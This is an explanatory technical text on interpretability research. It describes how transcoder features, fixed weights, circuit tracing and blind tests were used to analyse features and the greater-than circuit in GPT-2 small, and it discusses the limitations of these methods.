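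Each head provides its own fixed weight. GPT-2 small has 96 heads between its first and ninth MLP layers, so a feature in the first and a feature in the ninth are connected by one direct weight, 96 weights through single heads, and many more through sequences of heads. A complete description of the connection between two features is therefore much longer than you would expect from the simple formula.

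### De-embeddings

A token's embedding is one of the terms in the residual stream, so it also has a fixed weight to every feature, which is its dot product with the feature's encoder vector. Computing this for the whole vocabulary gives the feature's de-embedding:

W_Eᵀ f_enc

Here W_E is the matrix of all token embeddings. The result is a list of roughly 50,000 scores for GPT-2 small, one for each token, and researchers look at which tokens score highest. For one feature in the first layer's transcoder, the top five were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". Dunefsky and colleagues concluded that the feature generally fires on Polish surnames, without needing any text on which it was active. (The label is a little narrow, since "oglu" is a Turkish ending and "chenko" a Ukrainian one.)

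The same calculation works through an attention head. Replacing f_enc with W_OVᵀ f_enc gives the tokens that would most strongly activate the feature if the head attended to them.

De-embeddings are most useful in the first layer, where the stream contains little besides the embedding. Even there, the highest scores can mislead. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a one-layer transformer and fitted a transcoder with 4,096 features to its MLP. One feature fired strongly only on newline tokens, mostly in blocks of repeated declarations in computer code. Yet its largest positive weights came from position embeddings, which encode where a token stands in the text, and the newline token was far down among the weak positive weights. Some other whitespace tokens had the strongest negative weights, although the feature sometimes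 fired weakly on them.

The attention layer explains this. Positions contribute to this feature both directly and through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel. Attention also supplies input when the surrounding text looks like code, in similar amounts for newlines and other whitespace. The feature stays mostly inactive on other whitespace because the negative direct weights raise the amount of input it needs there. These negative weights, at the bottom of the list, were therefore the important part of the de-embedding.

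### What the derivation takes for granted

The residual stream is a sum by construction, but which terms an MLP layer receives depends on the model. In the Pythia models, for instance, a block's attention and MLP layers run in parallel, so the MLP layer doesn't receive the output of that block's attention layer.

The accuracy of the transcoder is a much larger assumption. In the toy case, the real MLP layer outputs (0.2, 2.8) at x = (2, 1), where the transcoder outputs (0, 3). The layer therefore really contributes 0.5 × 0.2 + 2.8 = 2.9 to the later feature. If there are no other layers in between, the full account is

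2 (stream before the layer) + 3 (transcoder feature) − 0.1 (transcoder error) = 4.9

Dunefsky and colleagues suggest including such errors in a circuit as separate nodes, which makes the totals correct. But an error node has no encoder vector, so its causes can't be traced.

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues tested whether transcoders compute their outputs in the same way as the real layers, using an 18-layer Anthropic research model. They made the same perturbations to the real model and to a replacement built from transcoder features, then compared how the later layers changed. One layer after the perturbation, the changes pointed in fairly similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement), with a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. These results are for cross-layer transcoders,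 though the directions agreed about equally well for ordinary ones.

Ameisen and colleagues caution that if a researcher suppresses a feature while holding the attention scores fixed, the features directly downstream are almost certain to respond as the weights predict, because the weights are dot products between what one feature writes and what another detects. The informative test is whether the features after those also respond as predicted.

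The derivation also assumes that the later feature is active, so it ignores the ReLU. Suppose the later toy feature has a bias of −1. Its activation is then 4.9 − 1 = 3.9, and removing the earlier feature's contribution of 3 lowers it to 0.9, matching the attribution. With a bias of −4, the activation is 0.9, and removing the same contribution lowers it by only 0.9, to zero. With a bias of −6, the later feature is inactive, but the formula still gives 3. Attributions therefore add up to the later feature's value *before* the ReLU.

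This matters most when a researcher needs to explain why a feature is inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the model recognises a name or a question. Explaining why the model makes up an answer requires explaining why a "can't answer" feature was inactive, but a circuit made only of active features doesn't include that feature.

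Another complication is that GPT-2's LayerNorm divides the stream vector by a measure of its spread before each layer. Dunefsky and colleagues treat this as multiplication by a constant, which they estimate for each token by comparing the vector's length before and after LayerNorm. If the constant is 0.5 on one token and 0.25 on another, a raw contribution of 3 becomes 1.5 on the first and 0.75 on the second. The constant scales all direct contributions to a feature on a given token equally, so their order doesn't change, but their sizes are comparable across tokens only after this correction.

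Treating the scale as constant also ignores that every component of the stream affects it. Suppose a model divides the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5. A feature that detects only the second coordinate then has a dot product of 0.8 with the result. If we remove the first coordinate, the length falls to 4 and the dot product rises to 1, even though the first coordinate contributed nothing to it directly.

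In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed every LayerNorm from the GPT-2 models with little effect on accuracy; the largest model's loss rose by only 0.03. In the modified models, a component's direct effect on the output scores can be calculated exactly instead of approximately. But attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation, did not become significantly more accurate. This suggests that most of its error comes from other nonlinearities. Ameisen and colleagues nevertheless suspect that holding LayerNorm's scale fixed is why their replacement model often badly mispredicted the size of a perturbation's effect even when it predicted the direction roughly correctly.

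Holding the attention scores fixed is probably the simplification that leaves out the most. A head computes its scores from the vectors of both the attending token and the token it attends to, so earlier features can change where the head attends as well as what it copies. Dunefsky and colleagues follow the 2021 framework of Elhage and colleagues and analyse only what the head copies.

Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which the analysis omits the key step. A text mentions "Aunt Sally", and when "Aunt" appears again, the model predicts "Sally". With the attention scores fixed, the analysis shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the head attended there because the preceding word was "Aunt". Similarly, when Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question, the analysis traced the answer to a feature on the tokens following option B, but not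 to whatever had identified that option as correct. Explaining the scores would mean attributing them to *pairs* of features, one on each token, which greatly increases the number of connections to examine.

### Large weights between features that never fire together

Even if every assumption holds, a large weight doesn't prove that one feature ever affects another. Suppose a feature for Korean text has a weight of 5 to a feature for cricket scores. When the Korean feature has activation 2, it adds 10 to the cricket feature's value before the ReLU. If everything else in the stream adds up to −30 whenever the text is Korean, the cricket feature stays at zero and the weight has no effect.

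*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) argues that superposition makes such weights unavoidable. In GPT-2 small, the 24,576 features of each transcoder share 768 dimensions, so unrelated features can't all have perpendicular vectors. If the vectors had random directions and length 1, a typical dot product would be about 0.04 in size, and the largest of 24,576 would be around 0.15.

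Olah and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small network that had to reproduce 100 features after compressing them into 20 dimensions. The only useful weights run from each feature to itself, yet the trained network also had weights between different features. When they trained a second network from another random start, the useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the weights between different features in one were unrelated to those in the other.

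Interference also seems to be common in real models. Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, and many led to features with no clear connection to games. They then sampled 1,000 features and checked about 150 million tokens of text. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active on the same token. (A longer search might have found some cases, so this is suggestive rather than conclusive.)

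They tried to correct for this by multiplying each weight by a measure of how often its two features are active together:

corrected weight = weight × mean(a_i a_j) / mean(a_j)

Here a_i and a_j are the activations of the earlier and later features. Suppose the earlier feature has activations 2, 1, 0, 0 on four tokens and the later one has 3, 0, 1, 0. The products average 1.5 and the later activations average 1, so a weight of 2 is multiplied by 1.5/1 and becomes 3. A weight of 5 between features that are never active at the same time becomes 0. For the game-name feature, many more of the top connections made sense after this correction.

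The correction has drawbacks. It ranks some tiny weights highly simply because their features often occur together. It also sets the weight between two features to zero if they never fire together, even though a strong negative weight may be the reason they don't. *Circuit Insights* (2025) adds that the result depends on the text used to count joint activations, so it is no longer a property of the weights alone. Ameisen and colleagues had more success when they narrowed the subject to addition. Among features active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems, most of the raw weights were interpretable. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 fed into features for sums ending in 5.

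The most direct evidence comes from Turner and colleagues, who measured how a one-layer model's loss changed when they removed a single weight. The token "IN" had its largest direct weight to the output token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so that weight could only make predictions worse. No transcoder feature lies on this path, so a poor transcoder can't explain this. But for a feature that fires on Chinese text, the strongest weights led to sensible continuations and improved the model's predictions.

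Turner and colleagues then ranked all 331 million weights in their expanded version of the model by their estimated effect on its output. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01. But in a random sample, nearly half of the weights improved predictions on average, though many only slightly. Filtering out interference would therefore still leave tens of millions of weights, while the original model had 2.9 million parameters. Turner and colleagues think a sparse description will require better units than the tokens and transcoder features they used.

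### Fixed weights between ordinary neurons

The same factorisation applies to MLP neurons. The dot product of a neuron's column in W_out with a later neuron's row in W_in is a fixed weight between the two. The earlier neuron's contribution to the later one is its activation times this weight, with no transcoder error involved.

Each of the two terms in the function at the start of this section is likewise a neuron with a fixed weight of 1 to y. The slope varied only because we connected x₁ directly to y and skipped the neurons. The gradient argument is therefore an objection to linking SAE features *across* an MLP layer, not to using the neurons themselves as units.

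A transcoder is meant to provide units that are easier to interpret, with fewer of them active on any one token. It doesn't reduce the number of fixed weights. Two MLP layers of GPT-2 small have about 9.4 million neuron-to-neuron weights between them, while their transcoders have about 604 million feature-to-feature weights. But few features are active at once. One transcoder that Dunefsky and colleagues trained on Pythia-410M averaged 44 active features per token, in place of an MLP layer with 4,096 neurons. Only the active features can contribute to a later feature on that token, whereas nearly all the neurons can, because a GELU neuron's activation is almost never exactly zero.

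Having fewer terms would help little if each one were as hard to interpret as a polysemantic neuron. A fixed weight from such a neuron is well defined, but it doesn't show which of the things the neuron responds to mattered. The case for transcoders therefore depends on their features being easier to interpret than neurons. Ameisen and colleagues prefer transcoders, but they expect that the same kind of analysis with raw neurons would also produce plenty of interesting findings.

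## Tracing a circuit, and nine blind tests on GPT-2 small

The attribution formula gives the contribution of one feature to another. To explain why a feature is active on a particular token, a researcher has to find the few contributions that matter among a very large number, then repeat the search for each contributor until reaching the words of the prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues automated this search. They then used the resulting circuits to work out what nine features respond to, without reading any of the text that activates them.

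### Searching backwards from one feature

Suppose a feature in layer 8 of GPT-2 small is active on token 37 of a prompt. (Layers and tokens are numbered from 0 here, so layer 8 is the ninth of twelve.) The eight earlier transcoders have 196,608 features on that token, though most are inactive. The feature's input also includes the outputs of 108 attention heads, each of which can copy from any of 38 tokens, and the token's own embedding. All of these are only one step away from the feature, and there are vastly more routes with several steps. The procedure therefore doesn't try every route. It is a greedy search, which keeps the N largest contributions at each step and drops the rest:

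1. Start with the active feature, the target. Its encoder vector is the direction to explain.
2. Score every earlier feature, attention head and embedding by its contribution to the target on this prompt. Keep the N highest. Each of these forms a path with two nodes.
3. Take the earliest node of each path and find the direction that matters for it. For a transcoder feature, this is the feature's own encoder vector. For an attention head, it is the old direction carried back through the head's weights, and the search moves to the token that the head copied from.
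4. Score everything before that node along the new direction. With N extensions for each of N paths, there are N² longer paths. Keep the N highest.
5. Repeat until the paths are as long as desired.

As before, the procedure treats attention scores and LayerNorm's scaling as constants.

Here is a made-up example with N = 3. The target has an activation of 5 and an encoder bias of −2, so its inputs add up to 7. Feature A in layer 6 contributes 3.0, an attention head copying from an earlier token contributes 2.0, and feature B in layer 0 contributes 1.2. The embedding contributes 0.5 and everything else together 0.3. The search keeps A, the head and B.

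The search now looks for what activated A. Suppose A has an activation of 1.5 and a weight of 2 to the target. If B adds 1.0 to A's value before the ReLU, then B contributes 1.0 × 2 = 2.0 to the target through A. If feature C adds 0.8, it contributes 1.6. Multiplying by the weights along each path puts all scores on the target's scale, so the search can compare a path through A with one through the head. On the token that the head copied from, feature D accounts for 1.5 of the head's score of 2.0. The path from the embedding through B to the target scores 1.4. The three best paths of this length are therefore B through A, C through A, and D through the head.

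The search takes little compute, but it can miss an influence that is spread across many features. If a hundred features each contribute 0.05, together they add 5 to the target, more than A does, yet none of them would make the top three. The search can also drop a node early on that would have led to an interesting path in a later round. A larger N makes both problems less likely, but gives the researcher more to read.

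### Merging the paths into a graph

The same feature often appears on several paths, so the next step merges the paths into one graph. This step must count each distinct route between a node and the target only once. In the example, A is on three of the paths found so far, which are the short path from A to the target and the two that extend it to B and C. All three include the same contribution of 3.0, so adding it once per path would give A a total of 9.0, which is more than the target's entire input. Counting it once gives the correct total of 3.0.

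B, however, reaches the target by two routes, directly (1.2) and through A (2.0), so its total is 3.2. Edges are scored in the same way. The edge from B to A scores 2.0, and the edge from B directly to the target scores 1.2. B's contribution through A is also part of A's total, so adding up the totals of all the nodes in a graph would count some contributions more than once.

The published example graph from Dunefsky and colleagues has only ten nodes, all on the same token: the target in layer 8, one feature each in layers 1, 2 and 3, two features in layer 0, three attention heads in the first block, and the embedding.

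A graph this small leaves out a great deal, and error nodes account for what is missing. In the made-up example, the three contributors that the search kept add up to 6.2, but the target's activation is 5. The target's error node is therefore −1.2, which combines its bias of −2 with the 0.8 from everything that the search dropped, including the transcoders' errors. B and C contribute 3.6 to A, but A's score is 3.0, so its error node is −0.6. Once every node has an error node, each node's score equals the sum of the scores feeding into it.

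A large error node indicates that the graph explains little of the corresponding node's value. A small one doesn't show that the graph is complete, because the omitted parts can cancel. If the bias is −2 and the dropped paths add up to +2, the error node is zero even though the search has missed a good deal. The sums also come out right for any transcoder, however bad, because the error nodes make up any remaining difference, so correct sums are no evidence that the graph describes the model correctly.

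### The rules of the blind test

Researchers usually learn what a feature responds to by reading the passages that activate it most. If they do this before tracing its circuit, they know what to look for. Someone who knows that a feature fires on citations will notice a feature for years in the circuit, and may overlook several others that make no sense. The circuit will then seem to explain the feature, even if nobody could have identified the feature from the circuit. Dunefsky and colleagues worried that this confirmation bias would lead them to overestimate their method.

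They therefore did the analysis blind. They picked features at random from the layer-8 transcoder and tried to work out what each one responds to, under three rules:

- They could not look at the tokens of any prompt, and could refer to prompts and tokens only by number.
- They could run the model on those prompts and use the resulting activations and circuits, as long as the tokens stayed hidden.
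- They could use anything that doesn't depend on a prompt, including the fixed weights between features and the de-embeddings, which list the vocabulary tokens that most strongly drive a feature.

Once they had settled on a hypothesis, they read the feature's top examples to see whether it was right.

These rules have a loophole. Layer 0 features tend to respond to a single token, so a researcher who can see which of them are active at each position, and can look up their de-embeddings, can work out much of the hidden prompt. The researcher could then guess the feature from the text, much as usual, with little help from the circuit.

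The restricted version of the test closes this loophole by hiding everything about layer 0 that depends on the prompt. Researchers can still see which features in later layers were active and look up the fixed weights that connect layer 0 to those features. They then have to infer what a layer-6 feature responds to from its weights, without knowing which of its possible causes was present. This is a much better test of the fixed weights, which are the main thing transcoders are supposed to add.

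### A semicolon in a citation

Dunefsky and colleagues describe feature 355 more fully than their other cases. They began with the prompts on which it was most active, identified only by number, and chose token 37 of example 5701, where its activation was 11.91. They found strong contributions from that token and three earlier ones.

| Token | Contributing feature | Clue to its meaning |
|---|---|---|
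| 31 | layer 0, feature 10109 | top de-embedding token is an opening parenthesis |
| 35 | layer 6, feature 21046 | strongest fixed weights come from two surname features |
| 36 | layer 0, feature 13196 | top de-embedding tokens are years such as 1973 and 1966 |
| 37 | layer 0, features 16632 and 9188 | top de-embedding tokens are variants of the semicolon |
| 37 | layer 6, feature 11831 | strongest fixed weights come from the same two semicolon features |

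Dunefsky and colleagues could interpret the layer-0 features from their de-embeddings alone. For each layer-6 feature, they found the layer-0 features connected to it by the largest fixed weights and looked at those features' de-embeddings. For feature 21046, these layer-0 features were the Eastern European and English surname features mentioned earlier.

This two-step reading gives a feature's general role, which may differ from what activated it on one prompt. On one input, the layer 0 features that contributed most to the surname feature were 23899, 16267 and 4328, none of which is among its two strongest fixed connections.

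In an early experiment, the same researchers tested whether the features with the largest fixed weights to a later feature also contribute the most to it on average over many prompts. They ranked the features of an earlier layer's transcoder by each measure. For a layer-5 feature and the layer-0 transcoder, the two top tens shared six features. For a layer-8 feature and the layer-2 transcoder, they shared only three. Both overlaps are far above chance, since two random sets of ten from 24,576 features would almost never share even one, but these are only two examples.

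Put in order, the clues were an opening parenthesis, three unknown tokens, a surname, a year and a semicolon. Dunefsky and colleagues guessed that the feature fires on semicolons between references in an academic citation. A second prompt gave a similar pattern and a small contribution from a layer-0 feature whose top tokens included "Accessed", "Retrieved", "Neuroscience" and "Springer", an academic publisher.

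They then read the examples. Token 37 was the semicolon in "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and other top examples were also semicolons in citations. Neuronpedia is a website that publishes features of language models with machine-written labels. Its label for this feature, written by GPT-4o-mini, is "semicolons used in citations or bibliographies".

The reconstruction is slightly off in one place. In the real text a comma separates the surname from the year, so token 35, just before the year, must be the comma. The surname feature was evidently active one token after the name ended. This makes sense if attention had already carried the information forward to the comma, but one could not infer it from the fixed weights from layer 0 alone.

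The hypothesis was also a little too narrow. The feature fires, though less strongly, on semicolons in parenthetical phrases without citations. Both prompts in the blind analysis, and the examples used to check the answer, were among those that activated the feature most strongly. Such a test can confirm what a feature responds to most strongly, but finding what else it responds to requires looking at weaker activations too.

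The test of feature 355 used the ordinary rules, which allowed clues from layer-0 features active on the prompt. Those features supplied the year, the parenthesis and the two direct semicolon clues. Under the restricted rules, only the two layer-6 features would have remained, one for surnames and one for semicolons. A researcher might still have thought of citations, but with much less evidence.

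### Five successes, two near successes and two failures

The appendix lists nine features. Dunefsky and colleagues judged their hypotheses successful for five, nearly successful for two, and failures for two (features 479 and 9030). The appendix table marks seven of the nine tests as restricted, but the main text says six of eight, even though it also gives the total as nine. Most likely someone added a ninth test and forgot to update that sentence. By either count, most of the tests used the stricter rules, so the overall result doesn't depend on reading the prompt through layer 0.

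Feature 479 responds to a stretch of context more than to any particular token. It fires in passages about economic statistics, a pattern Dunefsky and colleagues recognised only after reading its top examples. This kind of feature is probably hard for the method, because the evidence is spread over many modest contributions that differ from one prompt to the next, and the search returns only the largest few. A passage of economic statistics may contain amounts, dates, names of agencies and words such as "estimated", but none of these is required. In a citation, by contrast, each clue has its own place and comes from one recognisable kind of token.

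Neuronpedia labels feature 479 "phrases relating to estimated monetary values and financial assessments", which fits the theme that Dunefsky and colleagues saw in the examples but had not worked out from the circuits. They recorded a second failure on feature 9030, where they again saw the pattern in the examples after missing it in the circuits.

Even five successes in nine tests are good evidence that the weights and circuits contain real information about what features respond to, and that people can sometimes extract it. A feature could respond to thousands of things as specific as "semicolons in academic citations", so a random guess would almost never be right. Showing that this kind of extraction is possible doesn't require a large sample.

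Nine features are far too few to estimate how often the method works. If we treat them as a random sample, five successes are compatible with a true success rate between about 21% and 86% (a 95% confidence interval). Counting the near successes as well raises the range to between 40% and 97%. Both ranges apply only to one transcoder for one layer of one small model.

The judging also adds uncertainty that a larger sample would not remove. The researchers who proposed the hypotheses also decided whether they were right, with no fixed standard for a "near" success. They deserve credit for reporting the failures, but they could easily have made the test more objective. For example, they could have given someone else the nine hypotheses and the nine sets of top examples in random order to match. Random guessing would get one match right on average, so seven correct matches would be strong evidence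 that the hypotheses were informative. They could also have used each hypothesis to predict the feature's activation on new text, which would have shown that the citation hypothesis was too narrow.

Nobody also tried the same test with the MLP's own neurons, or with SAE features linked by gradients, for comparison, so it's unclear how much of the success is due to transcoders and how much to researchers patiently interpreting a list of suggestive tokens. Dunefsky and colleagues acknowledge that they present only a few qualitative case studies and that a more systematic analysis would strengthen their results.

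### Reading features from weights without a human

*Circuit Insights* describes the 2024 case studies as mainly manual and automates part of the work. One of its two methods, WeightLens, is designed to describe a feature from weights alone. It finds tokens with unusually large direct weights to the feature and earlier features with unusually large fixed weights to it. It also reuses the token descriptions of those earlier features, which already exist because it processes the layers in order.

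"Unusually large" means more than four standard deviations above the average for tokens in GPT-2, and more than three for earlier features. If the weights followed a bell curve, one or two of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would pass by chance, as would about 33 of the 24,576 features in an earlier layer. WeightLens therefore runs the model on the candidate tokens and keeps only those that activate the feature. The researchers in the blind tests had no such check and had to decide for themselves which large weights to believe.

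In GPT-2 small, 58.8% of features got a description that passed this check, compared with 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. The GPT-2 small figure and the five successes in nine measure different things. WeightLens succeeds if it finds a token that reliably activates the feature, with or without context. It would probably miss the citation feature, which needs a parenthesis, a name and a year before the semicolon. But finding such a token is easier than saying what the feature as a whole responds to.

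*Circuit Insights* used a language model to score the descriptions of about 250 features per layer of Gemma 2 2B. The WeightLens descriptions were about as good as those from the usual method of reading top examples, or better, on two measures: whether the description was clear enough to write new text that activates the feature, and whether the feature was more active on such text than on random text. They did worse on a third measure, whether the feature stays inactive on text that doesn't fit the description. As in the citation test, a description based on weights can be right about one thing that activates a feature but miss others.

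The features that WeightLens could not describe also tended to get poor descriptions from the usual method. Some features may be hard to describe precisely by any method, so a failed blind test doesn't necessarily mean that circuit analysis is at fault. Feature 479 doesn't seem to be one of these features, though, since its top examples revealed the theme that the circuits had not.

The second method, CircuitLens, is meant for features that depend on context. It takes prompts on which the feature is active, traces which earlier tokens contributed through attention heads, and hides all the others before asking a language model for a description. One feature in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B fired on words with no obvious common pattern. Hiding the irrelevant tokens revealed that the words referred to something definite or already mentioned, often after "the", "this" or "former". This is no longer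 a blind test, because the language model reads the text. But the circuit shows which earlier words caused the feature to fire, while activations only show where it fired.

### Replacing every earlier MLP layer

Correctly guessing what a feature responds to doesn't prove that the circuit accurately describes how the model computes it. Tracing starts from activations in the original model, so each transcoder receives the true input to its layer, and an error in layer 2 doesn't carry over into layer 3. If the circuits were complete, the target feature should behave much the same when transcoders replace the model's MLP layers and each one's output feeds into the later ones.

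Dunefsky and colleagues tried this for two of their features by replacing all the MLP layers before layer 8 with transcoders. The activation of the citation feature fell by 61%, from 12.484 to 4.855. The feature was still clearly active, so the transcoders preserve enough information to recognise a citation.

That number may overstate the damage, because the feature's threshold can turn a moderate loss in the input into a large loss in the activation. Suppose the inputs to a feature add up to 18 and its bias is −6, so its activation is 12. If the inputs shrink by 40%, to 10.8, the activation falls by 60%, to 4.8. The errors of eight transcoders can cause the loss by building up from layer to layer and by changing the attention scores, which the tracing procedure held fixed.

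The result for the other feature is more troubling. Feature 235 responds to the word "caught", but in the original model its activation depends strongly on how the word is used. It was 19.97 for "He was caught" and only 0.81 for "He caught the ball". With the earlier MLP layers replaced, the activations were 16.45 and 9.00.

| | "He was caught" | "He caught the ball" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.97 | 0.81 | about 25 to 1 |
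| Earlier MLP layers replaced | 16.45 | 9.00 | about 1.8 to 1 |

The replaced model still detects the word but has lost most of the distinction between the two uses. The activation for "He caught the ball" rose to eleven times its original value, so the errors did more than weaken the signal. Something in the original MLP layers keeps the feature almost inactive on that sentence, and the transcoders don't reproduce it well.

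A single pair of sentences can't show exactly what the original model distinguishes. It may be the passive voice, or just the presence of "was" before the verb. But the pair does show how a circuit can lead to a plausible but incomplete description. The feature gets most of its input from the token "caught", which both the greedy search and the de-embeddings are good at finding. A researcher could easily conclude that the feature simply fires on "caught", and the top examples would seem to confirm it, since all of them would contain the word. Dunefsky and colleagues used this feature to discuss how the greedy search can miss some of what the model does. To discover the difference, someone has to try a sentence that contains the word but leaves the feature nearly inactive, and a search that always starts from an active feature will never produce one.

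## The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small

The blind tests dealt with single features. To study a whole behaviour, Dunefsky and colleagues chose one that other researchers had already explained with neurons, which let them compare features and neurons in the same layer.

### The task and the 2023 neuron analysis

GPT-2 small almost always continues "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a number greater than 37. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, looked for the parts of the model that produce this behavior. They used sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", with 120 different nouns. They left out years like 1700, which GPT-2 reads as a single token, because the model would never have seen "17" followed by "00".

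Their main tool was path patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence, but replaced the activations along one chosen path with activations from a copy of the sentence whose start year ended in 01. If the normal start year ended in 32, a component that usually favours years after 32 will then favour years after 01. The path matters if this change makes the model's predictions worse.

In the resulting circuit, seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 (numbered from 0) attend to the start year and copy it to the last token. The MLPs in layers 8 to 11 then turn it into a preference for later years. When only this circuit received the normal sentence and the rest of the model received the 01 version, GPT-2 kept 89.5% of its score. Layer 10's MLP affects the output mainly through its direct path. Patching that path cut performance by 56%, while patching its path through layer 11 cut it by 16%.

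Hanna and colleagues then patched each of the layer's 3,072 neurons separately and found that most made almost no difference. No single neuron computed greater-than, and none could have, because the correct set of end years is different for every start year. A neuron always writes the same direction, so the start year only changes how strongly it favours a fixed set of end years. Together, the ten most important neurons gave a rough version of greater-than, and the top 100 or 200 gave a sharper one.

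### Direct logit attribution

To see which end years a neuron or feature favours, researchers use direct logit attribution. The model gives each possible next token a raw score, its logit, by taking the dot product of the final residual stream with a fixed vector for that token. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Since the stream is a sum, feature i's own share of the logit for token t is

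z_i · (f_dec,i · u_t)

where u_t is the token's fixed vector. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2, and its decoder vector has a dot product of 0.4 with the vector for "45" and −0.1 with the vector for "30". It adds 0.8 to the first logit and subtracts 0.2 from the second. The gap between them grows by 1, which makes "45" about 2.7 times more likely relative to "30" than it was before.

This calculation leaves out the feature's effects through later layers and ignores the final LayerNorm. Hanna and colleagues made the same calculation for neurons, and checked whether ignoring the LayerNorm mattered by patching the neurons' direct paths. Patching gave essentially the same patterns, which differed only in size.

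### From two-digit numbers to later years

Dunefsky and colleagues ran the model on 100 prompts with different start years. They ranked the features of the layer-10 transcoder by how much their activations varied across the prompts, because a feature that responds equally to 1712 and 1781 can't help the model determine which end years are too early. They then used the attribution formula for attention heads to trace the input of the relevant features back through head 1 of layer 9 to earlier features for two-digit numbers.

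The features that varied most each responded to a range of start years and raised the logits of later years. Several such features are necessary. Suppose, for example, that one is active for start years 30 to 39 and raises the logits of every end year from 40 up. For 1737 it misses only 38 and 39, but for 1731 it misses 32 to 39, and for 1745 it is inactive. Other features with shifted ranges have to fill these gaps, as groups of neurons did in the earlier analysis.

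The route through head 1 of layer 9 may not be the main one into layer 10's MLP. When Hanna and colleagues patched that MLP's inputs, they found that it relied mostly on the MLPs of layers 8 and 9. The head affected layer 9's MLP and, directly, the output. The two findings are compatible, because the transcoder analysis follows individual paths while patching a component changes everything that passes through it. But a description that goes straight from the head to layer 10 leaves out some of the processing in between.

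### The probability difference

Hanna and colleagues scored the model by its probability difference, which is the total probability of all end years after the start year minus the total probability of all the others:

Σ p(y) for y > start year − Σ p(y) for y ≤ start year

The probability difference ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose the start year is 37 and the model assigns a total probability of 0.85 to the years 38 to 99, 0.05 to the years up to 37, and 0.10 to tokens that aren't years. The probability difference is 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80. GPT-2 small averaged 0.817 on 10,000 sentences.

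Dunefsky and colleagues applied the softmax only to the year tokens, so the year probabilities add up to 1. In the example, the score becomes 0.80/0.90, or about 0.89. Scores from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

A model can get a high score without comparing any numbers, since always answering 99 gives a probability difference of 1 for every start year up to 98. Hanna and colleagues therefore also measured how sharply the probability rises around the start year, by subtracting the probability of the year just before it from that of the year just after it. This second measure matters because the fourth most important neuron in their analysis favours late years whatever the start year is.

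### The ablation curve

To compare the transcoder's features with the MLP's own neurons in layer 10, Dunefsky and colleagues kept only the k highest-ranked features or neurons, set the rest to zero and measured the probability difference. They did this for many values of k.

With fewer than 24 units, the features recovered more of the behaviour than the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th feature, number 5315, caused a sharp drop in the score. Even with all its features, the transcoder did not reach the original model's score. Keeping all 3,072 neurons does reach it, because that leaves the MLP layer unchanged.

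Feature 5315 raises the logits of all the end years by similar amounts, which Dunefsky and colleagues suggest may explain the drop. This can't be the whole explanation, because adding the same number to every year's logit leaves a softmax over the years unchanged. The drop must come from small differences between years, from the feature's effects on layer 11, or from the final LayerNorm. If the feature adds a long vector to the residual stream, LayerNorm shrinks everything else in the stream, including the preference for later years.

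A researcher could improve the curve by leaving out feature 5315, but would then be choosing features by their effect on the score meant to test them. Some neurons probably lower the score too, and a fair comparison would let the researcher discard those. The researcher should also choose the features and neurons using one set of start years and test them on another.

The shape of the curve depends on the order in which features are added, so the drop doesn't prove that feature 5315 is a mistake. Suppose it adds 3 to the logits of some early years, and a lower-ranked feature subtracts 3 from the same years. Adding the first without the second lowers the score, even if the two together reproduce the MLP's output exactly.

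### How fair was the comparison with neurons?

Setting units to zero disrupts the layer's output much more with neurons than with features. With k = 23, the test removes 3,049 neurons, nearly all of which have some activation on every prompt. It also removes 24,553 features, but nearly all of those were already at zero. A neuron whose activation is 2 on all 100 prompts carries no information about the start year, but setting it to zero still shifts the layer's output on every prompt. Thousands of such shifts can push the stream well outside the range that layer 11 normally receives. These shifts, rather than difficulty in finding the right neurons, may explain part of the neurons' poor performance at small k.

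Fixing the removed units at their average activation over the prompts would avoid much of the problem. Removing a unit with constant activation would then have no effect, and only the part of each activation that depends on the start year would be lost.

Averages would also fit better with the ranking, which orders units by the variance of their activations. A unit with an activation of 5 on every prompt has zero variance and ranks last, even if the layer's output depends heavily on it. Variance also doesn't reflect what a unit writes, so a neuron whose activation varies a lot may have a tiny effect on the years or favour the wrong ones.

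Hanna and colleagues ranked neurons by how much patching each one changed the probability difference, which is closer to what the curve measures. Their top neurons would probably have done better than the top neurons by variance. Ranking features the same way might also have improved the features' results, and feature 5315 would presumably not have ranked 24th.

The later paper *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* also recommends comparing transcoders with a stronger baseline, its pruned MLP layer, which keeps about 64 activations. It cites evidence that neurons can yield circuits as sparse and faithful as those from learned features. The pruning selects neurons separately for each token, which could matter here because different start years may rely on different neurons.

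The result with fewer than 24 units still shows that a few transcoder features can account for much of the layer's contribution to this task, but it is weak evidence that a few neurons could not do the same.

### Does the layer compute it this way?

The experiment removes features from the transcoder after it has replaced the MLP layer. Even if 20 features had recovered the full score, this would show only that those features are enough to produce the behaviour in the modified model. It would give little evidence that the original layer takes the same intermediate steps, detecting ranges of start years and raising later years.

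The prompts also make a short description easy to find. They differ in only one number, so the layer's output may vary in only a few ways, and many sets of units could reproduce that variation. Hanna and colleagues ran into a similar problem. When they reduced the inputs to the MLP layers to two dimensions, the start years lined up in order around a curve, which looked like a natural basis for comparing numbers. But removing those dimensions barely changed performance.

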